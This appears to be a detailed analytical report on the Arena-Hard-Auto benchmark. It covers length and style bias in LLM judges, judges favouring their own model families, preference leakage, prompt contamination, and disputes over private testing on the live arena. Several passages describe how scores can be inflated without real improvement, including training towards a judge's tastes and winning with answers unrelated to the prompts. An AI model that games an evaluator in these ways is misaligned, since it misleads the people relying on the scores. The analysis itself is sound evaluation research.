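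The voters' coefficient, 0.249, is for a length difference of one standard deviation. For voters to be as sensitive as the judge, that standard deviation would have to be only about 0.08 to 0.13 on the same proportional scale, equivalent to one answer being 18% to 29% longer than the other. Answers in real battles probably differ by more than that, since the models' average lengths on the v0.1 leaderboard range from under 300 tokens to over 850.

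GPT-4-Turbo probably rewards length more than arena voters do. The estimate ignores changes in formatting, and the triple weight for strong verdicts may inflate it. It also compares hard prompts with general arena traffic. Direct evidence would require a regression on judge verdicts and human votes for the same pairs of answers.

AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncorrected because people showed similar biases in the data they examined. The problem became clear when model developers began to compete on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues argue that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people. When they corrected for length, the models that lost the most places were mainly open-weight ones trained on preference data, which fits the theory that developers had been optimising for length.

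On Arena-Hard-Auto, length accounts for little of the overall ranking. The Spearman correlation between a model's score and its average answer length was 0.125, and −0.025 with style control. The difference in ability between a weak and a strong model affects scores much more than extra length can. Length matters mostly between models of similar ability, such as two checkpoints where only one has learned to write longer answers.

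### Style against correctness and safety

A judge that likes good presentation does little harm if it also notices mistakes. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts, before Feuer's 2025 experiment on whether verdicts follow from the stated criteria. They asked judges to rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as overall. The models were mostly versions of Llama-3-8B with different training, plus several GPT models and the tiny OPT-125M. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each rating and the overall score, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic:

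| Rating | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 1.00 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.91 |
| Safety | 0.83 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges put style first, but the correlation between style ratings and overall scores doesn't show how much weight the judges gave to style. Models rated highly for style were mostly also rated highly for correctness, so either could explain the overall scores. A judge's overall preference might also influence its style rating. The figure for conciseness is more informative because it shows that concise models gained almost nothing overall, even though conciseness was one of the judges' criteria.

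In the second experiment, the researchers made several versions of their best-scoring model's answers, each with one kind of change applied to every answer. For the "wrong" version, they altered one important fact in each answer by hand. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other versions, with instructions to leave the factual claims intact, and also served as the judge.

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost | A score of 40 would become |
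|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% | 36.8 |
| One important fact wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| As short as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% | 1.6 |

Shortening the answers lowered the score almost five times as much as making them wrong. This is a serious failing in a benchmark of technical questions, although the changes are not equally severe. The wrong version alters one fact in a long answer, whereas the short and sarcastic versions rewrite everything. Extreme shortening may also remove explanations that a reader needs, even if it keeps every factual claim.

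GPT-4o-mini is also a weaker judge than the benchmark's official judges, and it may have missed many of the kinds of errors that GPT-4-Turbo penalized heavily in LMSYS's comparison of judges. The experiment is better evidence about cheap judges than about the official setup.

Feuer and colleagues also compared the rankings of eight leading models on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM consist largely of questions with known answers.

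| Pair of leaderboards | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and the arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and the arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and the arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Arena-Hard-Auto correlates less with both knowledge-based benchmarks than the human votes do, as expected if style influenced the judge more than it influences voters. However, eight models are too few to establish this. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

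The paper's evidence from training is harder to dismiss. The team built SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests with known answers and ran it on models before and after preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Initial training data | Arena-Hard-Auto | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
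| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard-Auto scores rose by half or more while knowledge scores fell slightly in all three cases. The changes in instruction following were within the margins of error. Feuer and colleagues describe the Magpie model's answers as wordy, didactic and blandly polite, but the model still outranked GPT-4.

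Preference tuning may also have made the models more helpful in ways that SOS-Bench doesn't measure, such as explaining a solution clearly. The Arena-Hard-Auto figures appear to be plain scores, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain style control would have removed. But the table is good evidence that a model's plain score can rise a lot without the model knowing more or making fewer mistakes.

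### Later tests of the correction

By 2025 the case for style control was weaker. Liu and colleagues tested 23 models and found that style control slightly lowered Arena-Hard-Auto's correlation with the style-controlled arena ranking. Length control also lowered AlpacaEval's correlation, from 0.761 to 0.746. When they averaged each model's rank on each benchmark with its rank on IFEval, length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.891 to 0.925, but style control lowered Arena-Hard-Auto's from 0.946 to 0.936. With so few models, these differences are too small and inconsistent to show that either correction generally helps or harms.

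The corrections still removed much of style's effect on the scores, but they may have introduced errors of about the same size, such as the unusually high position of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, so it is not direct evidence about the v2.0 judges. A newer judge may favor long answers less, or may favor features that the four style terms don't cover.

Voters' tastes extend beyond those four terms. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an analysis from the time of Grok-3 and Claude 3.7, added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer as controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The ranking shifted again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropping and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rising.

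Very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones, and very negative answers won 54%. Arena suggests that negative answers win when visitors ask for them, for example with "Roast me". The judge in Feuer and colleagues' experiment nearly always rejected sarcasm, but nobody had requested it. A single coefficient for tone can't capture this difference, because the appropriate tone depends on the prompt.

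### What it means to control for style

One objection to style control is that style can be part of quality. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare result but more useful, because the reader can check each step. A numbered list makes installation instructions easier to follow. If long answers win because they explain more, a regression that attributes those wins to length underrates models that explain things well.

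LMSYS acknowledges this problem, calling its analysis observational and noting that step-by-step reasoning, for example, could increase both length and quality. It proposes randomised trials in which the researchers would vary length and formatting themselves. Dubois and colleagues likewise note that their method assumes the user wants a comparison at equal length. That assumption suits a developer who wants to know whether a model has become more capable, but it works less well if customers will read the answers exactly as the model writes them.

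The opposite objection is that style control removes too little, because a regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. The original four terms leave out emojis, friendliness, a confident manner and refusals, the last of which was one of the two differences that Interconnects noticed between GPT-4o-mini and Claude. LMArena's ranking software can take additional features, but someone has to decide which of them count as style, and this is unclear for refusals because a refusal could be an irritating habit or a correct decision.

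Both objections have a good answer if the benchmark is meant to reproduce the arena's ranking. The arena applies the same kind of correction to its human votes, so the benchmark only has to estimate what the style-controlled leaderboard estimates, without settling what counts as quality. Li and colleagues obtained their 98.6% correlation by applying the correction to both the benchmark and the arena.

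Correcting both rankings for style makes them comparable only if the two corrections remove equivalent things. The arena estimates its coefficients from votes, and Arena-Hard-Auto estimates its own from the judge's verdicts. Separate estimates make sense if the judge favors length more than voters do. But voters may reward long answers mostly because they are more informative, while the judge may also reward padding. The two regressions would then remove different mixtures of substance and style, even though both corrections have the same name. If the arena also starts correcting for emojis or tone, the benchmark has to do the same or it will be predicting a different ranking.

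A developer testing two checkpoints can compare their plain and style-controlled scores. If the same checkpoint leads on both, style is unlikely to explain its lead. If the order changes, the developer can have people read a sample of the longer answers and judge whether the extra text is useful.

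## Judges that favour their own kind of model

Every official judge of Arena-Hard-Auto comes from a company whose models are on the leaderboard. OpenAI makes GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4.1, and Google makes Gemini 2.5. A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers, or those of related models, higher than human voters do.

A high self-rating doesn't establish self-preference, because the judge's answers may simply be better. Suppose an OpenAI judge prefers OpenAI's answers to Anthropic's in 60% of comparisons. The judge has no self-preference if voters also prefer them 60% of the time, but a self-preference of 10 percentage points if voters are evenly split. Liu and colleagues found that models that judge well also tend to write good answers, so benchmark developers usually pick a judge whose own answers deserve high marks.

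Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations with a Bradley-Terry formula. If d is the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and a rival's, and b is the judge's bias towards itself, then

P(judge picks its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b)))

An unbiased judge would have b = 0. Self-preference is the gap between the two probabilities, averaged over all prompts. The same bias produces a larger gap when the models are close in strength, so self-preference distorts those comparisons most. If b is 0.4, or about 70 points on the arena's scale, the judge's own model wins 60% of the time instead of 50% against an equal model, but 92% instead of 88% against a much weaker one.

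An OpenAI baseline doesn't cancel the bias of an OpenAI judge. When an OpenAI model is compared with the baseline, the judge favours both answers equally and the model's score stays correct. Every other company's model loses 0.4 because the judge favours only the baseline's answer. With a neutral baseline, OpenAI's models would gain 0.4 and the others would keep their correct scores, so the gap between the two groups would be the same.

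### The 2024 check on GPT and Claude models

Li and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing the benchmark's ranking with the arena's Hard Prompts ranking. The table shows how many places each model moved up (+) or down (−) when the judge replaced the voters.

| Model | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0314 | +1 | +1 |
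| GPT-4-0613 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0314 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the only judge, the five GPT models rise by an average of 0.6 places, and the four Claude models fall by a published average of 0.8. With Gemini as a second judge, the published averages are a fall of 0.4 for GPT and a rise of 0.4 for Claude. Both Claude averages are slightly wrong, apparently because the totals were divided by five instead of four. The correct averages are a fall of 1.0 with GPT-4-Turbo alone and a rise of 0.5 with both judges.

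The pattern with GPT-4-Turbo as judge is what self-preference would produce. If the nine shifts were assigned to the models at random, only 3 of the 126 possible divisions would leave the Claude group as far down as it is. But that calculation treats the nine models as independent, and several are versions of the same model. Claude 2.0 and 2.1 account for three of the four places that Anthropic's models lost, so a judge that penalised some trait of Claude 2 could produce much the same table without favouring OpenAI. A shift of one place may also mean only that two models with nearly indistinguishable arena scores have swapped positions.

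Li and colleagues conclude that the combined judges are less biased. The averages support this, but the shifts of individual models don't show a more accurate ranking. GPT-4-Turbo alone misplaces the nine models by a total of seven places, compared with eight for the combined judges. The combined judges' errors are spread more evenly between the two companies, partly because they rank Claude 2.1 three places too high.

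### Four judges and an ensemble

The same paper compared four judges, and an ensemble of the two best, using 20 models and the arena's general English ranking from April 2024. All four judges are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | Confidence agreement | Separability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 0.069 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 0.170 |
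| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 0.196 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.5% | 89.5% | 0.065 |

The ensemble's confidence agreement is only 0.6 points above GPT-4-Turbo's, a difference of about one pair of models. Its separability is two points higher, or about four pairs. These gains are small given that two judges cost roughly twice as much as one.

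A judge can disagree with voters for reasons other than self-preference. Meta's Llama-3-70B has the lowest agreement of the four judges, but Meta itself released only one of the 20 models, Llama-2-70B-chat. Favouring that model could affect at most 19 of the 190 pairs, so most of Llama's errors must have another cause, such as overlooking mistakes in technical answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had only one relative in the test, Gemini Pro, so there was little chance to detect a preference for Google's models. A leaderboard with many Gemini models would be a stronger test.

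### Recognition and familiarity

A judge may be able to recognise who wrote an answer, even though it isn't told. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans. They showed a model two summaries of the same article and asked which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

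In a separate prompt, each model chose the better summary. The results revealed self-preference without human ratings. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with a probability of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with a probability of 0.6, the two add up to 1.3. They would add up to 1 if the judges were unbiased and agreed about quality. The extra 0.3 shows that each model favours its own summaries more than the other model does, but not how much each contributes to the difference.

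Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training articles, both exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the differently trained versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognise their own text. The judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, which suggests that the higher ratings were not due to better summaries.

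The correlation suggests that recognition causes self-preference, but Panickssery and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove this. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels of two texts, and these models showed the same linear relationship between recognition and self-preference. That could mean the two are linked however the model is trained, or that both depend on something else, such as how confidently the model answers any question about two texts.

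In another experiment, they kept the summaries the same but labelled each with its source, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the labels swapped. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own name. The labels had no clear effect on the other collection, and none on Llama 2 in either. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge would have to infer authorship from the text.

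A judge could also favour its own answers without recognising them, because they contain the kind of text it finds most predictable. Perplexity measures this. For a text of n tokens to which the judge assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

An answer's perplexity is 4 if the judge gives every token a probability of one quarter, and 20 if it gives every token one twentieth. A model tends to write tokens that it considers probable, so its own answers usually have low perplexity for it. If a judge scores familiar text higher regardless of quality, it will overrate its own answers and those of any model that writes similarly. This would explain a preference for a whole family of models more easily than a judge recognising its own answers would.

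Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the role of writing style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same engaging style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the version of Llama-3.1-8B without assistant training, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. This result fits both explanations, because rewriting makes the judge's own answers less familiar to it and also hides which model wrote them.

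### Preference leakage

Developers often train new models on answers written by stronger ones. The new model's answers may then resemble the stronger model's, and a judge related to the stronger model may score them higher for it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. It can favour models from any company, so a check that groups models by maker, like the one on GPT and Claude, would miss part of it.

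In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, were then trained on each set of answers. Both smaller models started from versions without assistant training, which reduced the risk that they had already learned another model's style. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another on Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval.

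The preference leakage score compares two judges. For each student, it takes the win rate from the related judge and calculates how far this is above the average of the two judges' win rates. It then averages the result over both students. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% against Gemini's student and Gemini gives it 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher. The same holds for Gemini and its own student, so the score is 20%. These are the scores on Arena-Hard-Auto:

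| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −1.5% | 1.0% |

The highest score means that, if both judges favoured their own students equally, each gave its own student about 69% of the wins, while the other judge gave that student about 31%. A developer could therefore move a model from clearly behind to clearly ahead by choosing the judge.

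The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that these judges have little preference for their own students, or that they share so many preferences that each favours the other's student just as much. The score can't distinguish between these cases because it measures only disagreement between judges. It also can't show which judge is wrong when they disagree, since the experiment has no human votes on the students' answers.

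The effect grew with the share of training answers that came from the judge. Within each of three model families, the smallest student had the highest score. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly surface features such as format. They trained every student on one teacher's answers before mixing in other data, so the table shows close to the worst case. Commercial models learn from many sources, but developers seldom disclose those sources, so an outsider can't calculate how much a given judge favours a commercial model.

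### Separating preference from quality

Studies from 2025 and 2026 try to hold answer quality constant. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimated quality with a panel of three models from outside the tested families: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The panel gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, so it underrated itself. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself mildly, because Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%.

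Among the Qwen2.5 models, self-preference fell from 41.7 percentage points for the smallest, the 0.5-billion-parameter model, to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The smaller figures are uncertain because the team checked the panel against people on only 100 prompts, and the two agreed on 74 of them. The panel also put Llama-3.1-70B's win rate three points higher than people did, an error larger than the self-preference measured in some of the big models.

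Some apparent self-preference may just be poor judgement on hard questions. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, so it will often pick its own wrong one by accident. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. They then replaced that answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge was more likely to vote for its own.

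| Judge | Task | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary task. In the rerun, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own. The earlier finding may therefore be largely due to how the experiment measured bias. However, the rerun used GPT-5, another OpenAI model, instead of human judgement to decide which summaries were inferior.

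The average also hides large differences between models. Several of the biggest Qwen and Llama models kept an excess of around 20 points on MMLU, and benchmark judges are big models too. The control may also miss family preference. If the replacement answer came from another Qwen model, a Qwen judge's bias toward the family's style would raise both votes and cancel out in the difference.

Roytburg and colleagues examine only the comparisons that the judge should lose, and find more self-preference in larger models. Chen, Wang and colleagues examine all comparisons and find less. These results are compatible. For example, a strong model that deserves to lose 10% of its comparisons and wrongly picks itself in 60% of those would add 6 points to its win rate. A weak model that deserves to lose 60% and wrongly picks itself in 40% of those would add 24 points. The weak model gains more because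 it has more comparisons it should lose, even though it favours itself less often in them. The total effect on the win rate matters most for a leaderboard, so this is somewhat reassuring about strong judges.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference using pairs of answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders. Its self-preference was how often it picked its own answer both times, minus how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own.

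| Judge | Picks its own answer both times | Picks a given outside answer both times | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no clear preference. Self-preference is evidently not a general rule, and a judge can also rank its own family's models too low. The results for the two DeepSeek versions show that a bias measured on one release may not apply to the next.

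The measure of quality is rough, since the two marking models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, twice the gap that counted as equal. The subtraction also doesn't remove a judge's preference for a particular style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The preference cancels out between two outside answers because each is equally likely to have that style, but the judge's own answers may have it every time. A judge that prefers detailed answers and writes them itself would therefore appear to favour itself, even if it rated any other detailed answer just as highly.

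This distinction matters less for predicting arena votes than for explaining the bias. A judge that overrates detailed answers ranks its own model too high whatever the cause, unless voters favour detail just as much. The studies in this group mostly define quality by the judgments of other language models, so none directly measures how a judge's ranking differs from the voters'.

For v2.0, a direct test would score the same answers with both GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 and check whether each judge ranks its own maker's models higher than the arena does. Yorke's comparison of judges can't show this, since both models she tested came from OpenAI. The test needs the arena's ranking because, if Google's models did better under Gemini than under GPT-4.1, Gemini might be overrating them or GPT-4.1 might be underrating them.

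### What the remedies leave unsolved

An ensemble reduces each judge's self-preference but doesn't remove it. If an OpenAI judge and a Google judge each favour their own maker's models by 70 arena points, averaging the two gives both companies an advantage of roughly 35 points over everyone else. OpenAI and Google are treated equally, but Anthropic's models and most open-weight models still score too low. Adding a judge from every company would even this out, but it would cost much more and probably bring in some weak judges.

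Averaging also leaves any error that the judges share. If each judge's errors have the same variance and a correlation of r with every other judge's, the share of that variance left after averaging k judges is

r + (1 − r)/k

If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0.6 (an invented value), averaging two judges reduces the typical error by 11% and averaging ten reduces it by 20%. Adding more judges can never reduce it by more than 23%. If all the judges reward padding or miss the same bug, averaging them will make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. Studies of self-preference that use a panel of judges to establish "true" quality have the same weakness.

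A judge from an unrelated family would avoid the problem, but a public leaderboard lists models from every major developer, so any strong judge shares a family with some of them. In a private comparison of two companies' models, a third company's model can judge, though one of the two may have been trained on the judge's answers. When a developer compares two checkpoints of its own model, most self-preference should cancel out because both have much the same relation to the judge. The exception is a checkpoint trained on new data from the judge's family, which could gain from preference leakage.

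Open-weight judges make bias easier to study because anyone can keep the same version, calculate the perplexity of each answer and repeat the test years later. But they are not more neutral. LongCat and DeepSeek-V3.2, which showed the strongest self-preference in Yang and colleagues' test, are both open-weight.

Changing the judge's instructions may reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. They describe their ordinary method as marking each answer separately, so some of the reduction may come from comparing answers directly, which Arena-Hard-Auto already does. Asking the judge to reason first is less promising, since Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference for some models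 but increased it for several Qwen models.

Correcting the scores with human votes comes closest to the benchmark's purpose. A developer could calculate how far, on average, the judge places each model family above or below its arena scores, and subtract that difference. The developer couldn't estimate this correction from the benchmark's own verdicts, as is done for style control, because the length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt but its maker doesn't. With a single judge, bias towards a family therefore can't be distinguished from that family being stronger.

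Correcting for a judge's bias towards its own family requires many models with stable arena scores. If individual models' benchmark scores differ from their arena scores by about 40 points for unrelated reasons, five GPT models and four Claude models would be enough to estimate the difference between the families only to within ±53 points. A margin of ±20 would take about 31 models in each family. By the time a family has that many, the judge and the models have changed. Preference leakage also doesn't follow family lines.

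Human votes are also an imperfect standard of quality. Chehbouni and colleagues point to decades of human evaluations with vague criteria and inconsistent instructions, and argue that agreement with such judgements doesn't make a judge valid. This matters less for predicting the arena's ranking, but a judge corrected to match human votes would reproduce the voters' mistakes, including any preference for confident wrong answers.

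## How the benchmark ages and how models are trained towards it

Arena-Hard-Auto becomes less useful over time because its prompts stay the same while models improve. Anyone can read the prompts, developers can train models on similar ones, and strong models beat the baseline on most of them. LMSYS foresaw the first problem in its April 2024 launch post, which listed freshness, meaning new prompts that models haven't seen, as one of three properties a chatbot benchmark needs.

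### Public prompts

Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. On a multiple-choice test, a contaminated model can repeat memorised answers. Arena-Hard-Auto has no answer key, but LMArena publishes the judge's verdicts in an online viewer. If a copy of that material gets into a model's training data, even by accident, the model is trained on the questions together with answers the judge preferred.

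Some developers may have had the prompts before the benchmark existed, because their models answered them on the arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) explains that a company serving its own model receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers can often request only 20% of the data.

Arena prompts also repeat. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere, the AI company where most of them work, received from the arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer who collects arena traffic for long enough could therefore train on some of Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts, or close copies, without downloading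 the benchmark.

### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena conversations helps. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest was Cohere's own data for instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. Each run lasted 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples in total.

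GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the v0.1 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's, so neither the judge nor the baseline was the official one. The third column of the table shows the win rates converted to the arena's scale.

| Arena data in the mixture | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | Equivalent gap, in arena points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
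| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The highest share of arena data raised the win rate by 112% in relative terms, and the first 30% produced three quarters of the improvement in arena points. The amount of training was the same each time, so extra training can't explain the result. Singh and colleagues did not try to tune the mixture or the settings, and they expect companies with more arena data could gain more.

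They describe the gain as overfitting to the arena because MMLU, their only test outside it, didn't improve. MMLU is a poor check, since it barely distinguished LLaMA-13B from Alpaca-13B. A model could become a much better assistant without any change in its MMLU score. The small drop in MMLU isn't evidence that adding arena data steadily lowers the score either, since the model with the most arena data scored higher than the one with 30%.

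The arena conversations may also have contained better answers than the data they replaced. If many of these answers came from stronger models, the 7B model could have learned skills that are useful beyond the arena. If some came from OpenAI's models, preference leakage could have raised its score from the GPT-4o judge. Training on equally good answers to prompts from other sources would show how much of the gain depends on the kind of question asked in the arena.

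LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues' experiment used a static set of 500 prompts and no human votes, so it doesn't represent the live arena. Singh and colleagues had relied on the benchmark's published 98.6% correlation with human rankings. But that correlation was measured across models that many companies built for many purposes, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained to score higher on the benchmark will also do better with voters.

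LMArena's objection is reasonable. But if training can raise a model's Arena-Hard-Auto score without making voters like the model more, developers who train towards the benchmark can no longer use it to predict how their models will rank in the arena. Human votes on the three models would show whether that happened with them.

### Training through simulated battles

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Arena Learning*, used a language model's verdicts as training data. They began with Mistral-7B, trained on just 10,000 chat conversations. In each of three rounds, the model competed with Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B and OpenChat-3.5 on new prompts, and Llama-3-70B judged the answers. Each round had three stages:

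- Where the model lost, it learned to reproduce the winning answer.
- It then learned from pairs of winning and losing answers to make the winning kind more probable.
- More such pairs trained a reward model, which scored the model's answers during a last stage of reinforcement learning.

| Round | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.2 | 8.2 | 54.4 |
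| 1 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 61.5 |
| 2 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 64.0 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 65.7 |

MMLU scores rose by 11 points in Luo and colleagues' experiment but stayed roughly flat in Singh and colleagues'. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues kept adding data to a model that had received very little training as an assistant, whereas Singh and colleagues replaced one kind of data with another within a fixed budget.

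The results for the larger model in the same paper are more consistent with overfitting. Luo and colleagues' version of Mixtral 8x22B scored 64.3 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 36.4 for Mistral's own assistant version, but it averaged lower on four tests with known answers, including MMLU (73.7 against 76.9). Its training opponents included GPT-4-1106-preview, the GPT-4-Turbo version that judges v0.1, so preference leakage may account for part of the 28-point lead.

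Luo and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by discarding the training prompts that most closely matched those of Arena-Hard-Auto and other benchmarks. This makes memorisation less likely, but the model was still trained on similar prompts and with a similar kind of judge. A filter could remove that advantage only by removing most of the training method.

Training isn't even necessary, since researchers have obtained high scores from judge-based benchmarks with answers unrelated to the prompts.

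### Private testing and unequal data on the live arena

Developers also optimise for the live ranking that Arena-Hard-Auto tries to predict. Singh and colleagues accuse the arena of favouring a few large companies, and LMArena disputes most of their claims.

| Charge by Singh and colleagues | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few companies tested many private versions and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. | Any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle. Cohere tested nine in the first months of 2025. |
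| The arena never disclosed this policy. | Its rules for unreleased models have been public since March 2024. |
| Testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points. | Selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect fades as new votes arrive. |
| Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. |
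| Google's models received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. | Open models account for 40.9%. The site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. |

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the model released after the 27 private tests ranked second on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues identified the private models by asking each one who made it, so a few attributions may be wrong. They also disclose that Cohere has its own models on the arena.

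Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, which received another 8.9% of the data. Together the two groups received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure for open models of 40.9%. The main dispute is whether it is fair for two companies to receive about as much data as all open models combined.

The disagreement over private testing is mostly about what counts as bias. If a company tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 347.4/√3,000, or 6.3 points, by Singh and colleagues' formula. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. If all 50 versions are equally good, the best score will be about 14 points too high on average, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11.

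Real versions differ in quality. In Singh and colleagues' example, the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Including random error raises the standard deviation of the measured scores to √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points. The best score is then about 47 points above the average. (Their own approximation gives 18 points for the earlier case and 56 for this one.) About 43 of the 47 points reflect a real advantage with voters and 4 are luck, so fresh votes after the release would remove only about 4 points.

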